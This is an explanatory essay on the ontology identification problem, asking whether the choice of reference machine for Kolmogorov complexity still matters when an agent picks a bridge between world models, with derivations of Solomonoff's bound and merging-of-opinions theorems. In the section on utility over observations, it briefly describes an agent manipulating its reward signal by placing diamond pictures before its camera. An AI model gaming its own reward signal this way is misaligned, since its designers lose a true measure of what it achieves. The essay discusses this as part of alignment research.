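# Does More Data Remove the Influence of the Reference Machine When Choosing a Bridge Between World Models?

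## What is a bridge between world models, and where does the reference machine come in?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that picks actions for the sake of their outcomes. To pick well, it needs a world model, which is a set of states its environment might be in, with laws for how those states change and what the agent will observe as they do. The literature on idealised agents often calls this an ontology. Engineers use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models that jointly predict observations and actions among the term's current meanings. It defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

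An agent may replace its world model with a better one. If its goals refer to things in the old model, it needs a bridge, which is a map from the new model's states to the old model's states. The bridge lets it keep judging outcomes by its old standards. Several bridges may look equally good, and a natural way to choose is to take the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest description. But which bridge has the shortest description can depend on the language used, so the choice of language may decide what the agent pursues.

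### Carbon before and after the nucleus

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent with a deliberately simple goal, to make as much diamond as it can. Its programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. They can define diamond precisely as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model represents each atom as a data record with a number for the kind of atom (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's utility function, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is, counts the records of kind 6 whose lists contain exactly four other records of kind 6.

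Experiments then produce results that atomic physics cannot explain, and the agent adopts nuclear physics. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no records of kind 6, so the utility function has nothing to count. Most people would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. This step, which Arbital calls "utility rebinding", is easy for people but hard to write down as a general rule.

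Without a bridge, the agent would pursue the wrong diamonds. Suppose it can consider only hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms. The simplest of those that fits the new experiments is a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside this imaginary computer and give no value to the diamonds within its reach. An agent that accepts nuclear physics would behave the same way if its utility function returned one constant value for every world without fundamental carbon.

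A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article objects that the difficulty arises only because the example writes a goal directly into a hand-made model of the world, which nobody sensible would do. An agent that had learned what a diamond is from its perceptions could apply the same learning procedure again once its model of physics changed, so the programmers would not have to write the bridge by hand. This is probably the better picture for realistic systems, but it still involves a choice of bridge. A procedure trained only on ordinary diamonds has to extend the concept to unfamiliar cases, and whatever determines which extension it produces acts as a bridge.

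### Composing utility with a map

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, formalized the problem using world models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the model produces an observation with probabilities that depend on the current state. A model therefore consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of observation probabilities.

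Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The scheme has three parts:

- u : O₀ → ℝ, the utility function, defined on old states;
- φ : O₁ → O₀, the bridge, which takes new states to old ones;
- u∘φ : O₁ → ℝ, the composite, which serves as the new utility function.

To value a new state s, the agent translates it into the old state φ(s) and evaluates u(φ(s)). In the carbon case, s is an arrangement of nuclei and electrons, φ translates it into atoms with bonds, and u counts the diamond as before. The agent is transferring its goal from the old model to the new one, but φ maps new states to old ones because u accepts only old states as input.

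De Blanc lets φ be uncertain. It may return a probability distribution over old states, and the natural value of s is then the average

u′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · u(o),

where o runs over the old states. If a new state corresponds with equal probability to an old state worth 0 and another worth 1, it is worth one half. Programmers need not wait for a crisis to use this, either. They could specify u on one model they understand and translate it to a whole family of alternatives before they turn the agent on.

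The composition is trivial and works with any φ, however it was found, but finding φ is hard. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to be a perfect or near-perfect correspondence when the models are identical or nearly so. The paper's method scores a map by how well each model can imitate the other through it, and it gave several local optima in a test on a toy corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. According to the Arbital article, nobody has even a candidate formula for rebinding, which seems too harsh on De Blanc's method.

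One could avoid bridges by defining utility over observations alone, since an agent's possible observations stay the same when its ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal that arrives among its inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and any signal is a proxy that the agent may find easier to manipulate. For example, an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of it.

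### Why more than one bridge will serve

Carbon-14 is a hard case for the obvious bridge. Its nucleus has six protons and eight neutrons, two more neutrons than the common form of carbon. It bonds like other carbon, which is a reason to map it to kind 6. But it also decays into nitrogen over thousands of years, and in the old model atoms of one kind never turned into another. A bridge can preserve the old chemistry by counting every six-proton nucleus as carbon, or preserve the old permanence of atoms by counting only the stable ones. The programmers never considered this case because their physics gave them no way to describe it. Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people would still have to decide how much to care even if they knew all the biological facts. Redefining a category in terms of its parts requires decisions about edge cases, and those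 decisions depend partly on values.

We should also expect rival maps for a more general reason. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a point made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can agree on every testable prediction and yet have radically different internal structures. If so, agreement about observations doesn't by itself give us a translation between those structures. Wentworth and Lorell add that people's concepts do seem to match in practice, since small children learn new words from a handful of examples. The problem may therefore be rarer in practice than its logical possibility suggests.

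Finally, some bridges are silly. One could map six-proton nuclei to carbon everywhere except in Denmark, or only until the year 2100. Such a map can fit all of the agent's experience so far, and there are endlessly many like it. Some principle has to narrow them down, and science already uses simplicity for this. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the formal versions of Occam's razor as a preference for the hypothesis with the shorter description when two fit the data equally well. They stress that this is an effective strategy for learning and doesn't assume that the world itself is simple.

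### Description length and the machine behind it

To compare descriptions one needs a fixed language for them. The theory uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The machine chosen for the purpose is the reference machine, and choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language. The description length of an object x on machine U, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

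K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A row of ten thousand 1s has a small K_U, because a short loop prints it. A typical record of ten thousand coin tosses has a K_U of about ten thousand, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. For a function, such as a bridge, K_U is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The agent already has both world models, so it is reasonable to let the program use them and to count only the extra instructions. No algorithm can compute K_U for every input, so the agent can only approximate the rule "take the shortest bridge".

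Description lengths also yield a prior, that is, a set of probabilities that an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Ray Solomonoff's idea, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, presents it, was to feed the machine random bits and ask how likely it is to print x. Each program p turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so x receives

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x.

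In its original form this sum was infinite. The solution is to require every program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The probabilities of all outputs then add up to at most 1. This is the universal prior. Every computable hypothesis has a positive weight because some program computes it. The shortest such program contributes the most, so each additional bit of description length roughly halves the weight.

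When there are data to explain, simplicity has to compete with fit. The two-part code is a rule for that competition. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, picture Alice sending data to Bob in two instalments: she first transmits a hypothesis, then the data in a code that exploits the hypothesis. The best hypothesis h for data D is the one that makes the whole message shortest, which means that it minimises

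K_U(h) + [−log₂ P(D | h)].

The bracket is the number of bits needed to encode the data using h. An observation to which h gave probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one to which it gave 1/8 adds three. In Bayesian terms, the rule picks the hypothesis that is most probable given the data, under a prior of 2^(−K_U(h)). If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, their brackets are equal and the rule picks the one with the smaller K_U.

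### What changes when the machine changes

All these definitions carry the subscript U. The invariance theorem limits how much it matters. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every object x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof needs only a compiler, a program on U that reads programs written for V and runs them. Let the compiler be c bits long, and let p be the shortest V-program for x:

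1. The compiler followed by p makes U print x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.
2. A compiler in the opposite direction, at most c bits long if c is the larger of the two lengths, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

Bédard illustrates this with LISP and Python. The shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every string. The theorem is restricted to machines that can run another machine's programs with a fixed number of extra bits, because a perverse universal machine might require its programs in tally marks, which lengthens them exponentially, and no constant can bound that increase.

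The constant is negligible for long objects, but for short ones it may be larger than the quantity it is supposed to correct. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and think it is not very meaningful to say that a particular string has complexity b. Shaw and colleagues have a similar reservation about two-part codes, whose guarantees hold up to a constant that matters less only as the data grow more complex.

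A choice between two bridges is a comparison of two particular short objects. Take the rival readings of carbon, and suppose that language U has a brief instruction for counting protons, while language V has a built-in list of stable nuclei and needs extra code to go beyond it. With invented but possible numbers:

| Bridge | Length in U | Length in V |
|---|---|---|
| Every six-proton nucleus is carbon | 41 bits | 45 bits |
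| Only stable six-proton nuclei are carbon | 43 bits | 42 bits |

An agent that measures in U adopts the inclusive bridge and treats carbon-14 from old reactor graphite as raw material for diamonds. An agent that measures in V adopts the exclusive bridge and leaves the carbon-14 alone. Converted to prior weights, the lengths put the inclusive bridge ahead by 4 to 1 in U and the exclusive one ahead by 8 to 1 in V. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which limits how much a bridge's length can differ between U and V but doesn't settle which bridge is shorter in either one when the gap is small. A lead of two or three bits is very small compared with the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

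### Bridges to the senses

The word "bridge" has another meaning in the same literature, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger discusses the link between an agent's observations and the physical states in its model. The example is an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees a sequence of colours and believes it lives on a grid of tiles. The laws of the tiles do not mention colours, so Cai needs a further hypothesis, a sensory bridge, about which tile states go with which colours. Without one, Cai would collect its visual data and then discard them.

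Simplicity matters for these bridges too. Cai can explain the same colours with simple physics and a complex link to the senses, or with complex physics and a simple link, and Bensinger worries about how to weight the complexity penalties for these two kinds of hypothesis against each other. But a sensory bridge helps predict what the agent will see next. Rival explanations of the colours so far can predict different next colours, so Cai can test them by waiting to see which colour appears.

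In de Blanc's scheme, the sensory bridge is the table in each model that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The map φ is separate. Once the agent has adopted O₁, it can forecast every observation from O₁'s tables alone, and it needs φ only to evaluate how good a state is. The diamond maker shows that an agent can have a sensory bridge and still lack a bridge for its values. In Arbital's version, the programmers give it a fixed rule for deriving its camera's data from any atomic world, but it still has no way to find carbon among the nuclei. From here on, "bridge" without an adjective means a map like φ, which carries values between models.

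In sequence prediction, a poor choice of reference machine causes an agent to make some early mistakes, but its influence fades as observations accumulate. This is probably because the data term in the two-part code can keep growing while the constant between machines stays fixed. In the carbon example, the 41 and 43 bits do not grow with the number of observations, and it is not obvious that any observation is relevant to the difference between them. It is therefore unclear whether more data also removes the machine's influence on the choice of a bridge.

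## Why does the choice of machine matter less and less in sequence prediction?

In each round of sequence prediction, the predictor sees the bits so far, states a probability that the next bit is 1, and then learns what the bit was. Many problems of induction fit this form. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, mentions tomorrow's weather, stock prices and the number that follows 1, 4, 9, 16 in an IQ test. Solomonoff proved that in this setting the total error of a predictor using the universal prior stays within a limit, however long the sequence, and that changing the reference machine raises the limit by a fixed amount. The proof is short, and it uses features of prediction that a choice between bridges may lack.

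### Averaging over every computable source

Suppose a source produces bits according to definite laws, which may be probabilistic. The true measure μ assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the source's output begins with x. For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^(−n) for every string x of n bits. For a source that prints the binary digits of π, μ(x) is 1 if π begins with x and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that some program computes μ, so μ has a description length K_U(μ).

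The predictor doesn't know μ, so it averages over all computable measures ν and gives the simpler ones more weight:

ξ_U(x) = (1/Z) · Σ 2^(−K_U(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all computable measures ν.

This average is the mixture. Dividing by Z, the sum of the weights (at most 1), makes the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted probability of a 1 after the string x is ξ_U(x1)/ξ_U(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Predicting this way is the same as updating the weights by Bayes' rule, so measures that gave the observed bits a high probability gain weight.

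Solomonoff's original construction, which feeds random bits to the machine, gives the same kind of bound if we rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next bit at each step. They need rescaling because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the two probabilities add up to less than 1.

### Solomonoff's bound

Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives everything from a single property of the mixture. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the one term that belongs to μ, and dividing by Z cannot make it smaller. Therefore, for every string x,

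ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(μ)) · μ(x).

If the shortest program for μ were 3 bits long, the mixture would give every string at least an eighth of its true probability. This property, called dominance, holds with the same factor for strings of any length.

The next step takes logarithms. Dominance becomes

ln [ μ(x) / ξ_U(x) ] ≤ K_U(μ) · ln 2.

To turn this into a statement about single predictions, let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1 and q the mixture's probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far q is from p:

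D(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is also the expected value of the logarithm of the true probability of the next bit divided by its predicted probability. Now the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the chain rule for the divergence. Writing p_t and q_t for the two probabilities in round t, and E for the average over the sequences that μ generates, we get

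Σ E[ D(p_t‖q_t) ] = E[ ln ( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ_U(x₁…xₙ) ) ] ≤ K_U(μ) · ln 2,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to n.

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which 2(p − q)² ≤ D(p‖q) for any two probabilities of a 1. Halving both sides of the previous result gives

Σ E[ (p_t − q_t)² ] ≤ K_U(μ) · ln 2 / 2.

This is Solomonoff's bound. The number of rounds n doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the sum stays below the same limit even if the rounds go on forever. Its terms must therefore tend to zero, and with probability 1 the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

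"Error" here means the gap between the mixture's probability and the source's. The mixture can't predict the tosses of a fair coin, but it learns to give each side a probability of one half. If the source produces one fixed sequence, such as the binary digits of π, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. A predictor that guesses 1 with the probability the mixture gives to 1 makes at most K_U(μ) ln 2 wrong guesses in expectation over the whole infinite sequence.

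### How large is the error budget?

Suppose the shortest program for a source has 100 bits on machine U and 200 bits on machine V. The bound on the total squared error is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7, with U and twice that, about 69.3, with V. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is then below 0.000035 with U and below 0.00007 with V. Taking square roots, the predicted probability typically differs from the true one by at most about 0.6 percentage points with U and 0.8 with V.

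A machine that adds c bits to the description of μ adds about 0.35c to the budget. The invariance theorem limits c, but the limit may be large. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2^30, which is about a billion. A billion extra bits would raise the budget to about 370 million, which guarantees nothing for a million predictions, because each squared error is at most 1 and their total therefore cannot exceed a million anyway. The constant becomes negligible only when the number of predictions is much larger than c.

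For most sources, a cleverer prior could not avoid these errors. Hutter notes that a counting argument makes a number of errors proportional to K_U(μ) unavoidable. For example, a sequence can begin with 100 bits in 2^100 ways, and averaged over all of them, no predictor guesses better than chance. A predictor can beat chance on some of them only by doing worse than chance on others.

A well-chosen machine does help with the sources it suits. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, treats the reference machine as the place to put a researcher's prior knowledge. Someone who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short names in the machine's language, which shortens the description of μ and reduces the error. On this view, the dependence on the machine is useful, and the theorem limits how much error a bad choice can add.

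The theorem bounds the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff concluded that the errors in individual bits must fall faster than 1/n, since their sum is finite. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that this doesn't follow, because the errors can be tiny for a long time and then grow again. In Solomonoff's own example, a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, and its errors grow again when the questions switch to linguistics. The theorem still holds because a source that produces both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that produces only algebra, so the bound was larger from the start. An observer who saw only the algebra questions couldn't have known how much more error the bound allowed.

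A similar bound holds with high probability as well as on average. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reports that the total squared Hellinger distance, a closely related measure of error, exceeds K_U(μ) ln 2 by more than a with probability at most e^(−a/2). For example, the probability of exceeding it by more than 10 is below 1%.

### A guarantee for every sequence

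Solomonoff's bound assumes that a computable source produces the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a companion result that drops this assumption and uses log loss. A predictor that gives probability p to the bit that occurs has a log loss of −log₂ p bits in that round, and the data term of the two-part code is the sum of these losses. The regret of the mixture relative to a predictor i is the mixture's total log loss minus that of i.

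If i has weight w(i) in the mixture, then on every finite sequence

regret ≤ −log₂ w(i).

By dominance again, the mixture gives the sequence at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it, so its total loss is larger by at most −log₂ w(i). With universal weights, this is at most K_U(i), the description length of the predictor. The mixture therefore never falls more than 100 bits behind a 100-bit predictor. It would lose that much by giving probability one half to each of 100 bits to which the predictor had assigned probability one. Over a million rounds, 100 bits is 0.0001 bits per round, and using a machine on which the predictor's description is 100 bits longer raises this to 0.0002.

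We can use the same argument to compare two machines, U and V. Suppose every measure's description is at most c bits longer on V than on U. If we ignore Z, every term in V's mixture is at least 2^(−c) times the matching term in U's. So V's total log loss exceeds U's by at most c bits on any sequence.

Two mixtures can differ little in total loss without their predictions ever converging. Sterkenburg mentions that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which this happens. Such sequences have probability zero under any computable source, so they don't contradict Solomonoff's bound, and a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins gives convergence under those sources without using description length. Sterkenburg also stresses the order of the choices. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the difference per observation goes to zero, but if we fix the data first,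 we can find a machine that makes the difference as large as we like.

### How many observations overturn a head start?

The bounds above concern total error. A more direct question is how long a bad prior can keep the wrong hypothesis in front. Let the right hypothesis have a description that is c bits longer than its rival's. Before any data arrive, the rival leads by 2^c to 1. Each observation then has some probability under each hypothesis, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the evidence in bits for the right one. Call the average amount of evidence per observation d. After n observations the evidence comes to about n·d bits, and it cancels the head start when

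n ≈ c/d.

With c = 40 and d = 0.1 this takes 400 observations. The rival starts with odds of about a trillion to one in its favour. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the right hypothesis by only 1.07 on average, but 400 observations are enough to cancel the rival's lead. Evidence of this strength is ordinary. For example, a coin that lands heads 68% of the time provides about 0.1 bits per toss against the hypothesis that it is fair. The figure of 400 is only typical, because luck can easily move the point where the odds become even by a hundred tosses in either direction.

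The same arithmetic applies to the two-part code. Poland and Hutter show that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the hypotheses' data terms differ by the number of observations times their divergence from the observed frequencies. The table gives the number of observations needed to overcome a head start of 40 bits, and one of 140 bits after a change of machine adds 100.

| Evidence per observation (d) | Head start of 40 bits | Head start of 140 bits |
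|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 40 | 140 |
| 0.1 bits | 400 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 bits | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| 0 bits | never | never |

The formula needs d to be above zero. If both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, the head start remains whatever it was.

A two-part code can select the wrong hypothesis forever even if every observation slightly favours the right one. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the true source prints only zeros and has a prior weight of 1/8. Its rival gives a 1 in round t the probability 2^(−t), which is one half in the first round, one quarter in the second, and so on. Every zero counts against the rival, but by less and less, so even an infinite sequence of zeros provides only about 1.8 bits of evidence against it. If the rival has the remaining prior weight of 7/8, its prior advantage is 2.8 bits, and the two-part code always selects it. The rival's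 predictions become almost perfect, so the error hardly matters to a forecaster, but someone who needed to know which hypothesis was true would permanently have the wrong answer.

### Picking one hypothesis costs more than averaging

A rule that takes the shortest bridge selects one hypothesis instead of mixing them all, so the relevant bound is the one for the two-part code. Poland and Hutter proved that the two-part code's predictions also converge to the true probabilities if the true source is among the hypotheses, but their bound on the total error is far weaker than the mixture's. They count the squared error for both possible values of the next bit, which doubles the figures used so far. On that count, the mixture's total error is at most K ln 2, where K is the description length of the true source. The bound for the two-part code is 2^K times a factor between 2 and 32, depending on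 the variant.

For K = 100, the mixture's limit is about 69 and the two-part code's is more than 10^30. An agent making a billion predictions a second would need tens of trillions of years before the second limit became informative. A change of machine that adds c bits to the description length adds about 0.7c to the mixture's limit but multiplies the two-part code's limit by 2^c.

A simple case shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. In it, 1,024 hypotheses have equal weights, so each has a 10-bit description. The true one predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts ones until a particular round and only zeros from that round on, with one such hypothesis for each of the first 1,023 rounds. Poland and Hutter consider a version of the rule that compares the best description of the data followed by a 1 with the best description of the data followed by a 0. In each of these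 rounds, exactly one hypothesis has the zeros begin now, and its description is as short as the true one's. The two descriptions tie, so the rule gives each bit a probability of one half in all 1,023 rounds, for a total error of about 512. The mixture's total error is at most 6.9, because it includes all the surviving hypotheses, nearly all of which predict another 1, whereas the two-part code uses only the best hypothesis on each side.

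Such cases may be rare in practice. Poland and Hutter also construct a slow case in which every hypothesis describes independent tosses of a coin and the true coin is fair. The total error again grows in proportion to 2^K, but the error falls roughly as 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable. Later results guarantee performance this good for independent draws with suitable weights, though the first example rules out a general guarantee. Selection rules therefore lack the mixture's general guarantee that a bad choice of machine adds only a modest number of errors, but these examples do not show that they usually predict badly.

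In the bridge problem, an agent that adopts the shortest bridge and uses it to value every outcome has selected a single hypothesis. So even if observations did bear on the choice of bridge, Solomonoff's bound would not show that the agent corrects an unlucky choice of machine with total prediction error proportional to c.

Approximation brings back the exponential dependence on K even for agents that average. Every real predictor has to approximate, because no program can compute a predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg gives the reason, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) therefore consider a predictor whose expected log loss,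 averaged over all sources by their prior weight, is within η bits of the mixture's. Its total squared error on a particular source can be of order K + η·2^K.

Their construction takes a string that has very low probability under the mixture but that the true source is certain to print, and replaces the N predictions after it with coin tosses. This hardly affects the average loss under the mixture, because the string almost never occurs there, but when the true source generates the data, all N predictions are bad. With K = 100 and η at one millionth of a bit, N can be around 10^24.

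The extra error, averaged over sources by their prior weight, is only of order η, which may be why learned predictors do well on most tasks. But that average depends on the machine. If the agent meets sources with different weights, each at most C times the old one, Li and Teng bound the average error by a quantity of order log C + C·η. Two reference machines can easily give the same source weights that differ by a factor of 2^c. With C = 2^c, the first term is only c, but the second is 2^c·η, which grows exponentially in c. The constant therefore reliably adds little error only for a predictor whose approximation error is small compared with 2^(−c).

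### Repeated rounds, feedback and errors that add up

In sequence prediction, the constant is harmless for the mixture because the rounds repeat, feedback follows each one, and the errors add up.

The total error budget is fixed, so the average error it allows per prediction shrinks as the number of predictions grows. A total of 69.3 is negligible when spread over a million predictions, but it allows any error on a single one. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the first round, or about any other round chosen in advance.

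Feedback lets the predictor correct itself. The probability q_t depends on all the bits before round t, and the chain rule works only because the predictor has seen them. If the bits stopped arriving after round 50, the weights of the hypotheses would stop changing, and the predictor could repeat the same mistake in every later round. A delay is less serious. Hutter notes that the mixture's forecasts of many future bits at once also converge to the true probabilities, so the method still works when the bits arrive late.

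Adding up the errors also makes sense only if no single error can outweigh the rest. This matters most when the agent acts on its predictions. Hutter considers decisions whose loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, and compares an agent that uses the mixture with one that knows μ. The square root of the first agent's expected total loss exceeds that of the second by at most √(2·K_U(μ)·ln 2). Suppose the agent that knows μ loses 10,000 points over a million rounds. With K = 100, the agent that uses the mixture loses at most about 12,500. With a machine that adds 100 bits to K, it loses at most about 13,600, a difference of roughly a thousandth of a point per round. The result depends on the one-point cap on each round's loss. If the agent can lose more in one early decision than in all the later rounds together, a small average error doesn't rule out a large loss, because the agent may make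 its worst error in that decision.

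## What do merging-of-opinions theorems promise, and on what conditions?

Merging-of-opinions theorems compare two predictors with each other, whereas Solomonoff's bound compares a predictor with the true source of the data. The theorems require neither a true source nor description lengths. In the best known of them, from 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which two agents who see the same data eventually assign nearly the same probabilities to all future data. People who claim that the choice of reference machine stops mattering as data accumulates often rely on this theorem.

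### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be two agents' priors over infinite sequences of bits. Both agents see the same bits and update by Bayes' rule. We measure their disagreement after n bits by the event on which they differ most:

dₙ = max |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|, over all events A.

An event is anything that the complete infinite sequence would settle, such as "the next bit is 1" or "in the long run, 30% of the bits are ones". The theorem covers only events, which will matter for bridges. The distance dₙ is 0 when the agents agree about every event and 1 when one agent is certain of an event that the other gives probability zero.

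The condition is absolute continuity. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Blackwell and Dubins proved that in this case

dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

So the agent with prior Q gives probability 1 to the disagreement disappearing. The agent with prior P may not, because P can give positive probability to events that have probability 0 under Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents give probability 1 to their opinions merging.

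The theorem concerns the whole future, not just the next bit. For example, suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by 0.45, but dₙ is 1 because each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other rules out.

### Why the disagreement fades

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, proves the theorem by following the likelihood ratio

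Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ),

which is how many times more probable the data so far are under Q than under P. The proof has three steps.

1. If the next bit is b, it multiplies the ratio by Q(b | data)/P(b | data). Averaged with P's own probabilities, this factor is 1, because P(b | data) cancels and Q's probabilities for the two bits add up to 1. So the agent with prior P always expects the next value of the ratio to equal the present one. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1.
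2. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit, Z_∞, is finite and positive with Q-probability 1.
3. The disagreement is half the distance that P expects the ratio still to move, divided by its present value: dₙ = E_P[ |Z_∞ − Zₙ| given the data ] / (2Zₙ). The numerator tends to zero and the denominator doesn't, so dₙ tends to zero.

Intuitively, agents who disagree about the future expect some future data to favour one of them. Once the ratio has settled, almost no such data remain.

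QuantEcon illustrates this with two agents who toss a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown. A sceptic starts with the density 8(1 − p)⁷, which makes heads improbable, and an optimist starts with 8p⁷. At first the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities are (1 + k)/(n + 9) and (8 + k)/(n + 9), which differ by only 7/(n + 9). In one simulation with p = 0.65, their probabilities for the next toss differed by about 0.01 after 600 tosses. Their disagreement about the whole future was still 0.23, down from 0.99, because they had rather different opinions about the exact value of p. The likelihood ratio of sceptic to optimist was settling near (0.35/0.65)⁷, or about 1/76, so the data favoured the optimist by only a limited factor.

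Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to that simulation. Both agents spread their probability continuously over all biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. They merge instead because both posteriors approach the same bell curve. A universal prior avoids this problem because it gives every computable bias, including 65%, its own positive weight.

### The convergence reply

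Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, reconstructs how defenders of universal priors use the theorem. Critics object that different machines yield different priors, so none of the priors can be objective. The defenders answer that all these priors converge on the same verdicts as data accumulate, which Neth calls the convergence reply. For the mixtures ξ_U and ξ_V of two machines U and V, the argument goes as follows:

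1. As in the earlier comparison of total log losses, each mixture gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The fraction is about 2^(−c), where c is the invariance constant.
2. The same fraction applies to every event, because the probabilities of finite strings determine those of all events. An event with positive probability under one mixture therefore has positive probability under the other.
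3. The two mixtures are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem each gives probability 1 to their merging.

Neth states the argument for Solomonoff's original construction, rescaled into proper probabilities.

The size of c doesn't matter here. Even if c is a billion, the fraction 2^(−c) is positive, which is enough for absolute continuity. Merging doesn't even require a fixed fraction. The sceptic and the optimist merge even though, for a long enough run of tails, the optimist's probability is as small a fraction of the sceptic's as we like.

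The convergence reply also avoids a common objection to the theorem. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that absolute continuity assumes a great deal of initial agreement, which Bayesian rationality does not require. Universal priors satisfy absolute continuity by construction, because they all give positive weight to the same hypotheses. The initial agreement remains, in the form of the assumption that some computable source produces the data.

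### No deadline, and some exceptions

The theorem doesn't bound how long merging takes. In a simplified example, two agents consider only two hypotheses: that the bits are zeros forever, and that they are zeros for a million rounds and ones after that. One agent gives the hypotheses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Their disagreement is exactly 0.8 for a million rounds and vanishes in the next one. The theorem would still hold if we replaced the million with any other number.

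Neth's example of a "gruesome" machine shows how a programming language can produce such priors. In an ordinary language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with suitable built-in instructions, the first program is longer, so after ten zeros the two priors can favour opposite predictions. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run convergence provides some objectivity, but notes that it gives no reason to prefer either prediction after a finite run of zeros.

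Merging can be slow even when the theorem's conditions hold. QuantEcon ran 80 simulations of the sceptic and the optimist, each time drawing the coin's bias from the sceptic's prior so that the theorem applied. The average disagreement was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It was largest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had given those coins very little prior probability.

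More data can also increase the disagreement temporarily. Another QuantEcon example has five possible outcomes. P gives each a probability of 0.2, while Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The initial disagreement is 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. Both agents expect it to increase their disagreement, to an average of 0.3 under P and 0.23 under Q. The second observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement.

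An agent that is unsure which machine to use can compare several at once. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, cite a theorem by Schervish and Seidenfeld for finitely many priors that are all absolutely continuous with respect to one another. For any margin we choose, with probability 1 there is a round after which all the priors and their weighted averages agree to within that margin. This would cover ten candidate machines, but it can't cover all universal machines together, because whatever round we pick, some machine favours a change of pattern just after it.

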